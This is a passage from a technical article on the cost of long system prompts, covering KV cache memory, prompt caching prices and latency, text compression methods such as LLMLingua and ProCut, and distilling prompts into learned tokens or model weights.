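The cache also limits how many users the chips can serve at once. Eight chips with 80 GB each have about 500 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for 76 users with 20,000 tokens each or 15 users with 100,000. Verma found that a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, left room for 245,088 cached tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip, and calculated that this is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or seven of 32,768. Serving fewer users at once makes each generated token cost more, because the cost of reading the parameters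 is split among fewer users.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia measured the combined effect in *You don't need long context*. They served each of three open models with different window sizes, sent requests of random lengths up to each limit, and generated 1,024 tokens per request. Generating a token with a 256K window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16K window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

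These ratios cover only decoding, because the inputs were already in the cache. They compare window settings rather than fixed prompt lengths, and the average request filled about half the window. All the inputs began at the start of the same text, so the server could store that text once. It would need separate memory for each user if their long inputs differed, so the ratios probably understate the cost of serving such users.

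Most system prompts would fit in the smallest window tested, so the ratios matter more for agents with long histories than for a chatbot with 10,000 tokens of rules. Belcak and colleagues also timed models on a desktop machine that served one request at a time, and several of the models took about twice as long per token at the longest inputs as at the shortest.

Belcak and colleagues point out that customers often don't see this cost, because providers usually quote one price per token for any input length. But OpenAI charges double for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a GPT-6 Astra request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching*, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

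Belcak and colleagues recommend compaction, in which the model writes a short summary of its progress and continues in a new conversation. On six sets of long tasks, limiting contexts to 8K–48K tokens changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. But compaction shortens only the history. Each new conversation still includes the full system prompt, which sets a minimum length for every request.

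### How prompt caching works

Suppose that an airline's assistant has 50,000 tokens of tool descriptions and rules. Prompt caching, as Anthropic describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. The first customer writes. The model processes the whole input, and the server saves the keys and values up to a breakpoint, which the developer has placed at the end of the rules. It files them under a hash, a short code computed from everything up to that point.
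2. A second customer writes. The server computes the hash of the new request up to the breakpoint and looks for a match.
3. If it finds one, it loads the saved keys and values, and the model only has to process the customer's message.
4. If it doesn't, it looks for a match at earlier points in the request. The model recomputes everything after the last match, or the whole input if there is none.

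Anthropic keeps the saved copy for five minutes by default and restarts that period each time a request uses it. Developers can pay more to keep it for an hour. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours on its newer models. Google Cloud automatically caches prompts for up to 24 hours, though it drops most of them earlier. It also lets developers set their own lifetime for a storage fee.

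The match has to be exact because later keys and values depend on earlier text. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token itself and its position. From the second layer on, it also depends on the tokens before it, because attention has mixed in their values. If the prompt opens with the date, changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" alters the keys and values of every later token, including those in an unchanged refund rule 40,000 tokens later. The model then has to process the whole prompt again. Putting the date after the rules avoids this.

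Changes outside the rules can have the same effect. In Anthropic's service, tool definitions come before the system prompt, so editing one tool invalidates everything after it. Turning web search on or off also changes the system prompt. Some programming languages write the fields of a past tool call in random order, which breaks the match from that point on.

A badly placed breakpoint can prevent cache reuse even when the rules never change. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that requests with the same long opening but different final questions never reused the cache. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.6 and later models by default save the prompt up to the end of the latest eligible message, which in this case includes the customer's question. The next customer asks something else, so the saved version doesn't match.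 Placing the breakpoint after the rules fixes this.

Caching can also fail because of routing. OpenAI keeps saved prompts on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute, some requests may go to a machine without a saved copy. On most of Anthropic's current models, developers can avoid a cache miss when they add an instruction mid-conversation by appending it as a new system message, which leaves the original prompt unchanged.

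### What a 50,000-token prompt costs

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Both cost $10 per million tokens written to the cache for the shorter lifetime. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million on Fable and $0.40 on Astra. The table shows what the airline would pay for its 50,000-token prompt alone:

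| Cost of the prompt | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One request without caching | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| One request that writes the cache | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| One request that reads the cache | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| 1,000 requests without caching | $400 | $400 |
| 1,000 requests, one write and 999 reads | $10.49 | $20.48 |
| 1,000 requests that all miss and write again | $500 | $500 |

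Caching cuts the cost of the prompt by 95% to 97% when it works, but raises it by 25% if every request misses the cache. On either model, caching saves money if a little over a fifth of requests hit the cache. OpenAI describes two example deployments in which about 70% and more than 90% of input tokens came from the cache.

Traffic affects cost as much as the prompt's design does. If the airline's assistant receives one request every ten minutes, a five-minute cache on Fable always expires before the next request, and the prompt costs $72 a day, compared with $57.60 without caching. A one-hour cache costs $0.80 to write, but each request renews it, so the daily cost falls to about $2.23.

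For an agent that makes 30 calls to complete one task, the airline's prompt would cost $12 on Fable without caching and $0.30 with a warm cache (one that hasn't expired). The agent's growing history adds to the cost. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *Context is a voting chamber* (2026) describes an agent whose context reaches 23,000 tokens after ten calls. By then it has read a total of about 119,000 tokens from the cache, which costs about six cents at Claude Opus 5 prices.

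### How long users wait

The companies' own figures show the largest time savings. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, an announcement from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports that caching reduced the time to first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 for a 100,000-token prompt, and from 1.6 seconds to 1.1 for a 10,000-token prompt. These savings of 9.1 and 0.5 seconds are close to the prefill times calculated above, but this may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models or the hardware behind these figures.

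Lumer, Nizar and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC measured the effect independently in *Don't Break the Cache* (2026). They ran web-research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, using 40 sessions for each model and caching method. For the baseline, they put a random code at the start of each prompt so that the cache never matched.

| Change with caching | Cost, system prompt cached | TTFT, system prompt cached | TTFT, whole context cached |
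|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −81% | −11% | −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −79% | −23% | −22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −41% | −6% | −6% |
| GPT-4o | −46% | −31% | +9% |

Caching reduced cost far more than delay. Providers choose how much to discount cached text, but caching can't save more time than prefill took. The delay also includes network time, queuing and the processing of new text. GPT-4o became slower when the agents cached everything, perhaps because the server spent time saving search results that no later request used.

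Differences of a few percent in such tests may be noise. In a separate, noisier trial, Lumer and colleagues included 500-token prompts, which were too short for any of the providers to cache. Three models still appeared 10% to 18% slower with caching turned on. With 50,000 tokens, caching clearly shortened the wait, from 4.3 seconds to 1.7 for GPT-4o.

A model can be slow to start answering even when the prompt is short. Verma sent 16 requests per second, each with 512 input tokens, to two models. Qwen3-8B began its answers after about 0.1 seconds on average. Qwen3-32B took between 4.5 and 9.8 seconds, depending on how many tokens the server processed at a time, probably because requests were queuing. For an overloaded service like this, adding capacity may help more than shortening the prompt.

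Anthropic and OpenAI also let developers load a prompt into the cache before any user arrives. Without this step, the first user after the cache expires waits for the full prefill.

### One prompt for many users

Caching avoids computing a shared prompt twice, but the chips may still read the cached prompt separately for each user. With 32 users and a 20,000-token system prompt, a simple server reads the prompt's 6.6 GB cache 32 times to generate one token for each user, even if it stores only one copy.

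Two methods from 2024, RelayAttention and Hydragen, remove this repetition. The server computes attention over the system prompt for all users together, which requires only one read of the shared cache. It then computes attention over each user's own conversation separately and combines the two results:

$$o=\frac{Z_s\,o_s+Z_u\,o_u}{Z_s+Z_u}$$

Here o_s is the weighted average of the values in the system prompt, and Z_s is the sum of e raised to each of the prompt's scores. o_u and Z_u are the same quantities for the user's conversation. The result equals ordinary attention over the whole text, apart from rounding. In the example, the server would read about 203 GB less at every step. The method helps most when many people use the same long prompt at once and their own conversations are short.

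Serving software now stores shared prompts automatically. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, divides the KV cache into blocks and reuses them when a new request starts with the same text. Some serving programs also use the single shared read, which they call cascade attention. Verma found that vLLM's caching made each query 5.4 to 8.3 times faster in a test with a prefix of about 3,000 tokens and 40 queries. Caching brought no gain when identical prompts arrived in a single batch, because the server was already sharing most of the work.

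Turning caching on also altered the text of 30% to 52% of answers across three models, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Anthropic states that its own caching leaves the response identical, but Verma didn't test Anthropic's service. The changes did no consistent harm. On school math problems, 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong and a similar share went from wrong to right, and average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Verma did not isolate the cause of the changes.

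Commercial providers don't share saved prompts between customers. If they did, an outsider could submit a guess at another company's system prompt and learn from a fast reply that the guess was right.

### What caching leaves in place

On Fable 5.2, cutting a cached prompt from 50,000 tokens to 25,000 saves only half a cent per request. But caching does not speed up decoding or make the model more likely to follow the rules, because the full prompt still occupies the context window and the model still attends to all of it.

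Storing the conversation with the provider doesn't change this either. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) describes a trial feature of Anthropic's service that keeps the conversation on the server, so the developer sends only the new message. The server still puts the whole conversation together for the model on every turn.

A longer prompt can cost less than a shorter one. OpenAI's newer models don't cache prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, and at the usual cache prices, ten requests with a 221-token prompt cost slightly more than ten with a 1,024-token one. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers consider adding useful material to short prompts, but tells them to check that the model's behavior stays stable. Lumer and colleagues go further and advise developers to make system prompts as large as their design allows. Their advice is based only on cost and speed. Expanding a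 500-token prompt to 1,024 tokens saves about two cents over ten requests at $8 per million tokens, which isn't worthwhile if the added text consists of rules that make the others harder to follow.

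## Trials of shortening the prompt's text

Caching makes a long prompt cheaper to send, but the model still has to follow every rule in it. A developer can also shorten the prompt. The methods in this section produce ordinary text, so they work with any model, including commercial ones whose internals developers can't access. Most of them were designed for documents and worked examples, and the trials provide much less evidence on whether shortening preserves rules.

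### Deleting the tokens a small model can predict

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Microsoft that most later work builds on. A small language model estimates the probability of each token in the prompt, given the text before it. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. The method deletes the tokens that carry the least information, on the theory that a large model can do without words that a small one can predict.

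The software sets a budget for each part of the prompt before deleting anything. By default, it keeps 85% of the instructions and 90% of the user's question, because the answer depends directly on them, and makes the remaining cuts in the worked examples. It first drops whole examples, then splits the remaining text into 100-token segments and scores each one, taking into account the compressed text before it.

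Suppose a 3,000-token prompt has 200 tokens of instructions, a 100-token question and 2,700 tokens of examples. Compressing it 5× leaves 600 tokens. The instructions keep 170 and the question 90, so the examples shrink to 340, about an eighth of their original length. Jiang and colleagues report compression of up to 20× with little loss, but that requires a lot of examples to cut. At the default setting, a system prompt containing only instructions would shrink by just 15%, or about 1.2×.

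### What one deleted word can do

Suppose an airline's prompt contains the rule "Do not promise a refund unless the airline cancelled the flight."

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | Do promise a refund unless the airline cancelled the flight | The assistant refunds everyone except the passengers who qualify |
| "unless" | Do not promise a refund the airline cancelled the flight | The assistant may refuse the passengers who qualify |

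Predictability is a poor guide to which of these words matter. If ten rules in a row begin with "Do not", a small model might give "not" a 90% probability after "Do", which means it carries 0.15 bits of information. A word like "refund", at 1% probability, would carry 6.6 bits, so LLMLingua would delete "not" long before "refund".

The same deletion usually does less harm in a document. An article about refunds probably repeats its main points, and a reader with one question needs only some of them, whereas a system prompt may state a rule only once. Deleting "not" from a rule also leaves a clear instruction to do the wrong thing, with no sign that information is missing.

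Compression can also damage numbers. In an example from *Parse Trees Guided LLM Prompt Compression* (2024), LLMLingua cut "1988" in a news text to "8". A similar cut to "24 hours" would change a refund deadline.

### Learning which words to keep

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, trained a small classifier to choose which words to keep, instead of choosing them by predictability. To create the training data, they asked GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts only by deleting words, in chunks of up to 512 tokens, and labeled each original word as kept or dropped. Unlike LLMLingua's model, the classifier uses the text on both sides of a word. To halve a prompt, it keeps the highest-scoring half of the words in their original order.

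GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered 87.8% of questions about meetings from the full transcripts and 86.9% from transcripts compressed 3.1×. It answered 67.5% correctly when LLMLingua compressed the transcripts, although by only 2.5×.

In one of the paper's examples, a city report recommends three resolutions and describes each one. GPT-4's shortened version still mentions "three resolutions" but lists only two. A classifier trained on such examples could learn to drop one rule from a list of three.

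Newer methods are faster or work on larger units, but they too were built for material other than system prompts. *DiffuMask* (Zheng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) deletes many tokens in parallel and shortens prompts for reasoning tasks by up to 80%. *PC-SubMax* (2026) selects whole sentences, so it can't delete a lone "not", though it can delete a sentence that contains an exception. It relies heavily on the user's question. Without the part that measures relevance to the question, its score on one question-answering test fell by 22 to 31 points.

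A developer who compresses a system prompt in advance doesn't yet know the user's question. Recompressing the prompt for each question would change its text and prevent the exact match that caching requires.

### Removing whole sections

*ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LinkedIn, deals with prompts much closer to a consolidated system prompt. LinkedIn's templates had grown to thousands of tokens as teams added instructions, examples and rules of thumb. The method divides a template into sections, estimates how much each contributes to performance on the task, and removes the least useful ones. The simplest way to estimate a section's contribution is to delete it, rerun a set of test cases and see how far the score falls. The paper reports that the method removed 78% of the tokens in production, a ratio of about 4.5×, while performance stayed the same or improved slightly.

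Removing whole rules suits system prompts better than deleting tokens, which can garble a rule. A lawyer can also read the list of removed rules. The shortened prompt has fewer rules, and the number of rules seems to affect adherence more than the number of words does.

The weakness of this method is that a section looks useless if no test case depends on it. Suppose a rule about children flying alone matters in one conversation in a thousand. A random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of including no such conversation (0.999²⁰⁰), and the rule would appear to contribute nothing. Developers would need to write test cases for rare but serious situations, or protect the rules that cover them from removal.

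Independent evidence on ProCut is scarce. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) compares several compression methods but leaves out ProCut because no suitable public implementation was available.

*StateGate* (2026) also treats a prompt as a series of statements, and it assigns every cut to one of four compression strategies. Its theoretical analysis concludes that the reduction is "absolutely safe and traceable", but the argument supports only "traceable". It shows that the tokens removed at each step add up to the total. A developer can use this to find which step removed a rule, but not to determine whether the model can do without it.

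### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

A model can also shorten the prompt by rewriting it, which keeps the grammar intact but can change the content. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 altered wording and sometimes invented material even when they told it only to delete words, so they discarded the 5% of samples with the most new words.

In *Local-Splitter*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) had a small model on the user's machine rewrite prompts before they went to a larger model. The small model rewrote the system prompt once, at the start of a session, and the chat history and documents on every call. This reduced the larger model's combined input and output tokens by 19% to 22% on three kinds of work, but increased them by 2.6% on general chat.

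The researchers told the small model to copy file paths, names and numbers exactly, but it still sometimes dropped a file path, and the larger model's answer got worse. They also estimate that a coding agent's system prompt of 3,000 to 8,000 tokens could shrink to about 400 without losing important instructions, but they didn't check individual rules to test this. The trial used only ten synthetic samples for each kind of work, and it used a 4-billion-parameter model in place of the large one.

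### When compression saves time

Compression takes time too. It shortens the wait only if

$$T_{\text{compress}}<T_{\text{prefill}}(L)-T_{\text{prefill}}(L/k)$$

where L is the original length in tokens and k is the compression ratio. On the 70-billion-parameter server from the previous section, prefill would take about 3.0 seconds for 48,000 tokens and 1.3 seconds for half as many. Compression would therefore have to finish in less than about 1.75 seconds.

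*Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) timed prompt compression in more than 30,000 runs. On an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, LLMLingua-2 took up to 3 seconds to compress 48,000 tokens, and the original LLMLingua took 21 seconds at a compression ratio of 1.5×. For a 4,000-token prompt, LLMLingua-2 took about three times as long on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming card, as on the A100, and about five times as long on an Apple M1 Pro laptop.

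They then used LLMLingua-2 on an A100 and measured the time to first token, including compression:

| Model and how it was served | Effect of compression |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face Transformers (basic software) | 3–4 times as fast above 2,000 tokens, at ratios of 5× or more |
| Mistral 7B, vLLM | Slower up to 4,000 tokens, at ratios of 5× or less |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vLLM | Up to 1.4 times as fast at 16,000 tokens; no gain up to 1,000 |
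| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, commercial service | No reliable gain; sometimes less than half as fast on long prompts |

Better serving software leaves less prefill time to save by shortening the prompt. The commercial models in this test are old, but newer services are unlikely to have slower prefill software.

A fixed system prompt mostly avoids this problem because a developer can compress it once, before any user arrives. In the 48,000-token example, the time saved would make up for even 3 seconds of compression by the second uncached request. The server can also cache the shortened prompt, since it stays the same. But caching the original already removes most of its prefill time, so compression saves little more. Better adherence to the prompt would be a stronger reason to compress it, but none of these speed tests measured adherence.

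Kummer and colleagues also checked answer quality after compressing prompts by an average of 3.7×. Summary quality declined little, even at 5.7×. Accuracy at finding a numbered passage sometimes fell below 50%, because compression had removed the paragraph numbers. A system prompt with numbered rules that refer to each other could have the same problem. Accuracy on some classification tasks that relied on worked examples fell by up to 52%.

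### When a shorter prompt produces a longer answer

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so a shorter prompt can cost more if it makes the answers longer. Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, studied this with a crude form of compression, keeping only the first words of a prompt. Johnson made 5,400 calls to three models, using two sets of coding problems and one set of math problems.

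Johnson explains the results with a measure called instruction survival. It divides a prompt into segments, gives each a weight for its importance, and adds up the weights of the segments that remain whole:

$$\Psi=\sum_j w_j\,\psi_j$$

Here w_j is the weight of segment j, and ψ_j is the probability that the method keeps it. If a method keeps only the first words, ψ_j is 0 or 1.

Prompts in MBPP, one set of coding problems, open with a standard phrase and state the task later. Keeping 30% of such a prompt leaves something like "Write a Python function to solve". This opening has a weight of 0.15, so Ψ is 0.15. In the other set, HumanEval, the name and inputs of the required function come first and are kept, so Ψ is 0.72.

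When the prompt was cut to 30% of its length, the average answer from DeepSeek's chat model on MBPP grew about 56-fold, from 18 tokens to 1,020. Most of those answers hit the 1,024-token limit and would otherwise have been longer. Its answers on HumanEval grew about fivefold. GPT-4o-mini's answers roughly doubled in length on average across all three sets of problems.

The measure usefully describes the damage but hasn't yet been tested as a predictor. Johnson chose the weights by judgment, and the math problems had a middling Ψ of 0.41 but about elevenfold growth, more than HumanEval. Some of the growth on MBPP also has a simpler explanation, which is that the cut removes the sentence "Only provide the code" from the prompt. A system prompt that lost its rule on answer length could have the same problem in every conversation.

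### A randomized trial in production

Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, ran a trial on 1,199 instructions from a working system in which AI agents assign tasks to each other. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, then randomly assigned the instructions to six groups and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three groups kept a fixed share of the text. The "adaptive" group cut repetitive passages hardest, and the "recency" group cut the opening hardest and protected the end.

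| Group | Input tokens | Output tokens | Change in cost | Similarity to uncompressed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 107 | 916 | – | – |
| Keep 80% | 88 | 788 | −14.1% | 0.76 |
| Keep 50% | 61 | 664 | −27.9% | 0.72 |
| Keep 20% | 40 | 946 | +1.8% | 0.62 |
| Adaptive, about 50% | 74 | 786 | −14.5% | 0.76 |
| Recency, about 50% | 65 | 704 | −23.5% | 0.73 |

Shorter answers account for 96% of the saving that makes keeping half the text look like the best choice. At the model's prices, 46 fewer input tokens save about $0.00014 per request, and 252 fewer output tokens save about $0.0038. The model may have written less because part of the task was missing.

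Johnson and Lee measured quality by similarity, which compares the general meaning of two answers but doesn't show whether either one completed the task. They had hoped to find a setting that saved at least 30% with a similarity of at least 0.85, but no group reached either figure.

Outputs were 3% longer under the harshest compression, but this could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 30% shorter to 44% longer. About a fifth of the answers in that group exceeded 1,200 tokens, often because compression had removed a reference to earlier work or broken up a numbered list.

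The trial was also smaller than planned because the account ran out of credit. Only 358 requests succeeded, about 60 per group. Most were short, and only six came from the longest third of the instructions. The researchers had built in support for LLMLingua-2, but the reported run used simple truncation, so it provides little evidence about methods that choose words more carefully.

The cost equation that Johnson and Lee set out is still useful for system prompts. If compression keeps a share r of I input tokens, the original answer has O tokens, and an output token costs c times as much as an input token, the answer can grow by a factor of up to

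$$1+\frac{(1-r)\,I}{c\,O}$$

before compression loses money. In the trial, halving the prompt left room for only 1.2% growth. Halving a 10,000-token system prompt with 300-token answers leaves far more room. At Claude Fable 5.2's ordinary prices, the answers could become 4.3 times as long. If the prompt is already in the cache, however, growth of just over 8% would cancel the saving.

### Obeying a limit and getting the content right

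Similarity scores can miss a broken rule, because an answer may have the right content in the wrong form. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) scored content and rule-following separately. Nine models had to explain concepts such as recursion and photosynthesis in exactly 35 words. GPT-5.1 shortened each prompt of about 135 words to four different lengths, and three AI judges scored the answers.

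Compliance was lowest, averaging 6.5 out of 10, when the prompt was cut to about 27 words, a fifth of its original length. It averaged 8.0 with the full prompt and 8.1 with prompts of about two words. The accuracy of the explanations rose slightly with prompt length, without a similar dip, so a developer who checked only the content would have missed most of the drop in compliance.

Baxi suggests that a two-word prompt gets a short answer, while a medium one leads to an explanation without making the limit stand out. In a follow-up at 27 words, Baxi removed phrases from the system prompt that asked for "helpful" and "comprehensive" answers. Average compliance then rose to at least 0.95 out of 1 for every model. Baxi treats this as evidence about the models' training, but only the prompt's wording had changed. A simpler reading is that the request for a comprehensive answer conflicted with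 the 35-word limit.

The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The follow-up reports average compliance of 0.08 to 0.29 before the change, while the main experiment found 6.5 out of 10 at the same length, and their lists of models don't match. The study also tested only one rule, in prompts far shorter than most system prompts, so the danger zone at 27 words doesn't carry over to a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

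### Checking that each commitment survives

A compression method that preserved each of 80 rules with 99% probability would preserve all of them only 45% of the time, if the losses were independent. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, therefore propose checking rules one by one. A commitment is any statement that can change whether a later answer is correct, such as a limit, a decision or a ban. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

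1. A model or a set of fixed rules extracts the commitments from the original text. Each record says what the commitment covers, whether it is mandatory, and which passage it came from.
2. The software puts different wordings into one standard form, so that "no external libraries" and "don't use libs" match.
3. It ranks the commitments and writes them out compactly.
4. It extracts commitments again from the compressed version and compares the two lists.
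5. If an important one is missing or doubtful, it restores the original passage, allows more tokens or leaves the text uncompressed.

Besides missing rules, the comparison can catch a "must" that has become a "should", a changed number, a lost negation, or an exception attached to the wrong rule. It can't catch a commitment that the first step missed.

Trukhina and Vashkelis tried five formats on five short texts of 68 to 131 tokens, each with 12 to 15 commitments:

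| Format | Change in length | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose summary | −68% | 61% |
| Structured prose | −24% | 100% |
| JSON | +29% | 100% |
| Their compact notation | −22% | 100% |
| Their shortest notation | −42% | 94% |

They acknowledge that they wrote the compressed versions, listed the commitments and did the scoring themselves. They propose having an independent model recover the commitments from the compressed text alone, but they haven't run that test. They also didn't measure whether a model obeys the compressed versions. Their new notation did no better than carefully structured prose, which is easier to read and which models are already trained on.

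Their policy for system prompts is more cautious than most of the methods above. It rules out the shortest notation for safety policies and developers' rules unless a validated formal version of them exists. A developer could also apply the idea without new notation, by writing at least one test conversation for each commitment and running it with both the original and the shortened prompt. That would catch a rule that is still in the text but no longer affects the answer.

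## Trials of replacing the prompt with learned tokens, trained weights or a smaller cache

Unlike the methods in the previous section, the three approaches here don't leave a text that people can read and correct. A developer can replace the prompt with learned tokens, train its effect into the model's weights, or store a smaller version of its KV cache.

Most of these methods rely on context distillation. The model with the prompt serves as a teacher, and a student without the prompt trains to give the same probabilities for each next token. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, credit the idea to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022). They write the training loss as

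$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p(y\mid t,x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid t,x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where t is the prompt, x the user's message, y a possible answer, p the teacher and q the student. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when teacher and student agree completely. Suppose a passenger asks for a refund, and the teacher gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Nobody has to write model answers, because the teacher supplies them.

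A student that matches its teacher perfectly under this loss also breaks the system prompt's rules wherever the teacher does. Because the loss is averaged over the training messages, the student could also lose a rule that matters in one conversation in a thousand and still have a very low loss.

### One learned token in place of the prompt

Mu, Li and Goodman developed an early version of this idea, called gist tokens. During training, they placed a special token after each instruction and changed the attention mask so that later tokens could attend to the special token but not to the instruction. The model therefore had to compress the instruction into that token's keys and values. After training on about 130,000 examples, it could do this for new instructions without further training.

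The instructions were short, averaging 26 tokens in the hardest test, so a single gist token compressed them 26×. Human judges preferred the gist model's answers to those of an uncompressed model 52.3% of the time for LLaMA-7B and 40.6% for FLAN-T5-XXL, where 50% would mean equal quality. Gist tokens cut operations by up to 40%, but FLAN-T5 ran only 4.2% faster and LLaMA 6.8%, because moving data took much of the time. LLaMA ran about 1% faster with gist tokens than with ordinary caching of the instruction.

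The gist model sometimes lost the exact wording of an instruction. One instruction listed categories for news headlines, including "Arts & Culture", and the model answered "Culture". It could similarly alter a legal phrase that a system prompt requires word for word.

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, train a separate token for each prompt, which they call a Behavior-Equivalent Token. The model's weights stay fixed. Training changes only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The method has three parts:

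1. Once for each model, train a reconstruction token that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it.
2. Train the new token so that, when the reconstruction token follows it, the model writes out the original prompt.
3. Let the model answer user questions with the full prompt, and train the new token to produce the same probabilities in the prompt's place.

If the prompt consists of tokens s₁ to sₘ, b is the new token and a is the reconstruction token, the loss for the second part is

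$$L_{\text{recon}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(s_j\mid b,a,s_{<j})$$

The loss for the third part, L_KD, is the average KL divergence between teacher and student over the tokens of the teacher's answer. Before computing it, the method divides the teacher's and student's scores by two, which flattens the probabilities and gives more weight to the teacher's less likely tokens. Training minimizes 0.1 × L_recon + 0.9 × L_KD. After training, the method drops the reconstruction token and puts only the new token before the user's message.

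The reconstruction loss works poorly on its own. When Dong and colleagues trained a token only to reproduce the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.5% of a set of school math problems, compared with 82.0% with the full prompt. Distillation alone raised the score to 76.6%, and using both raised it to 81.7%. The fact that a model can recite a prompt from a token is therefore no evidence that it will follow the prompt when given the token.

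Dong and colleagues report that one token retains about 98% of the full prompt's performance. That figure divides the token's score by the full prompt's score, which flatters the token when the model already does well with no prompt. The last column below instead gives the share of the prompt's benefit that the token kept, calculated from the paper's scores:

| Model and task | No prompt | Full prompt | One token | Share of benefit kept |
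|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, persona | 17.7 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, persona | 41.8 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 105% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, persona | 60.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 38.8 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, math | 42.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, math | 70.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 73.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 70.0 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 106% |

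The token still did well in six of the eight cases. The 62% for the smallest model means little, because the prompt added only 1.6 points.

On an Nvidia A100, the token cut the time to first token by 10% to 23% for persona prompts of about 337 tokens, and by 28% to 59% for math prompts of about 1,584 tokens. The largest saving was 70 milliseconds. Training one token took about 3,900 trillion operations, slightly more than one prefill of a 20,000-token prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. Each use saved 8.1 trillion operations, so it took about 481 uses to save as much computation as the training required. Prompt caching already avoids most of the prefill work, so with caching it would take far more uses.

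The results are weak evidence about prompts with dozens of independent rules. All four models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The persona prompts described a character and added a few rules, such as never admitting to being an AI. GPT-4o compared each answer as a whole with a reference answer and did not check the rules one by one. The math prompt consisted mainly of worked examples, which all show the same format.

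Dong and colleagues found that 100 to 180 user questions were enough to train a token. A sample that small, like ProCut's test cases, could easily miss a rarely used rule. The reconstruction loss covers every word of the prompt, so it might preserve such a rule, but the test with reconstruction alone gives little reason to rely on that.

### Training the prompt into the weights

The original form of context distillation changes the student's own weights and removes the prompt entirely. The student trains on answers that the teacher wrote, so it isn't trained to continue its own answers, including any mistakes, which it has to do when deployed.

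*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, addresses this by having the student write the practice answers without the prompt. The teacher then reads each answer with the prompt in place and gives its own probabilities for every token. The method also reverses the divergence, swapping p and q in the sum. The older version mainly penalizes the student for neglecting something the teacher might write, while the reversed one penalizes it for writing something the teacher wouldn't. The second error matters more for rules about what an assistant must never promise.

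They tested system prompts for answering medical exam questions and for classifying harmful posts (the safety task). Training took 50 steps of 128 examples.

| Accuracy | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
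| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The trained models beat the prompted models they were copying by 4 to 14 points, so they must have learned something besides the prompt. They were trained on questions from the same datasets as the test questions, which probably helped. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for the same effect in another of their experiments.

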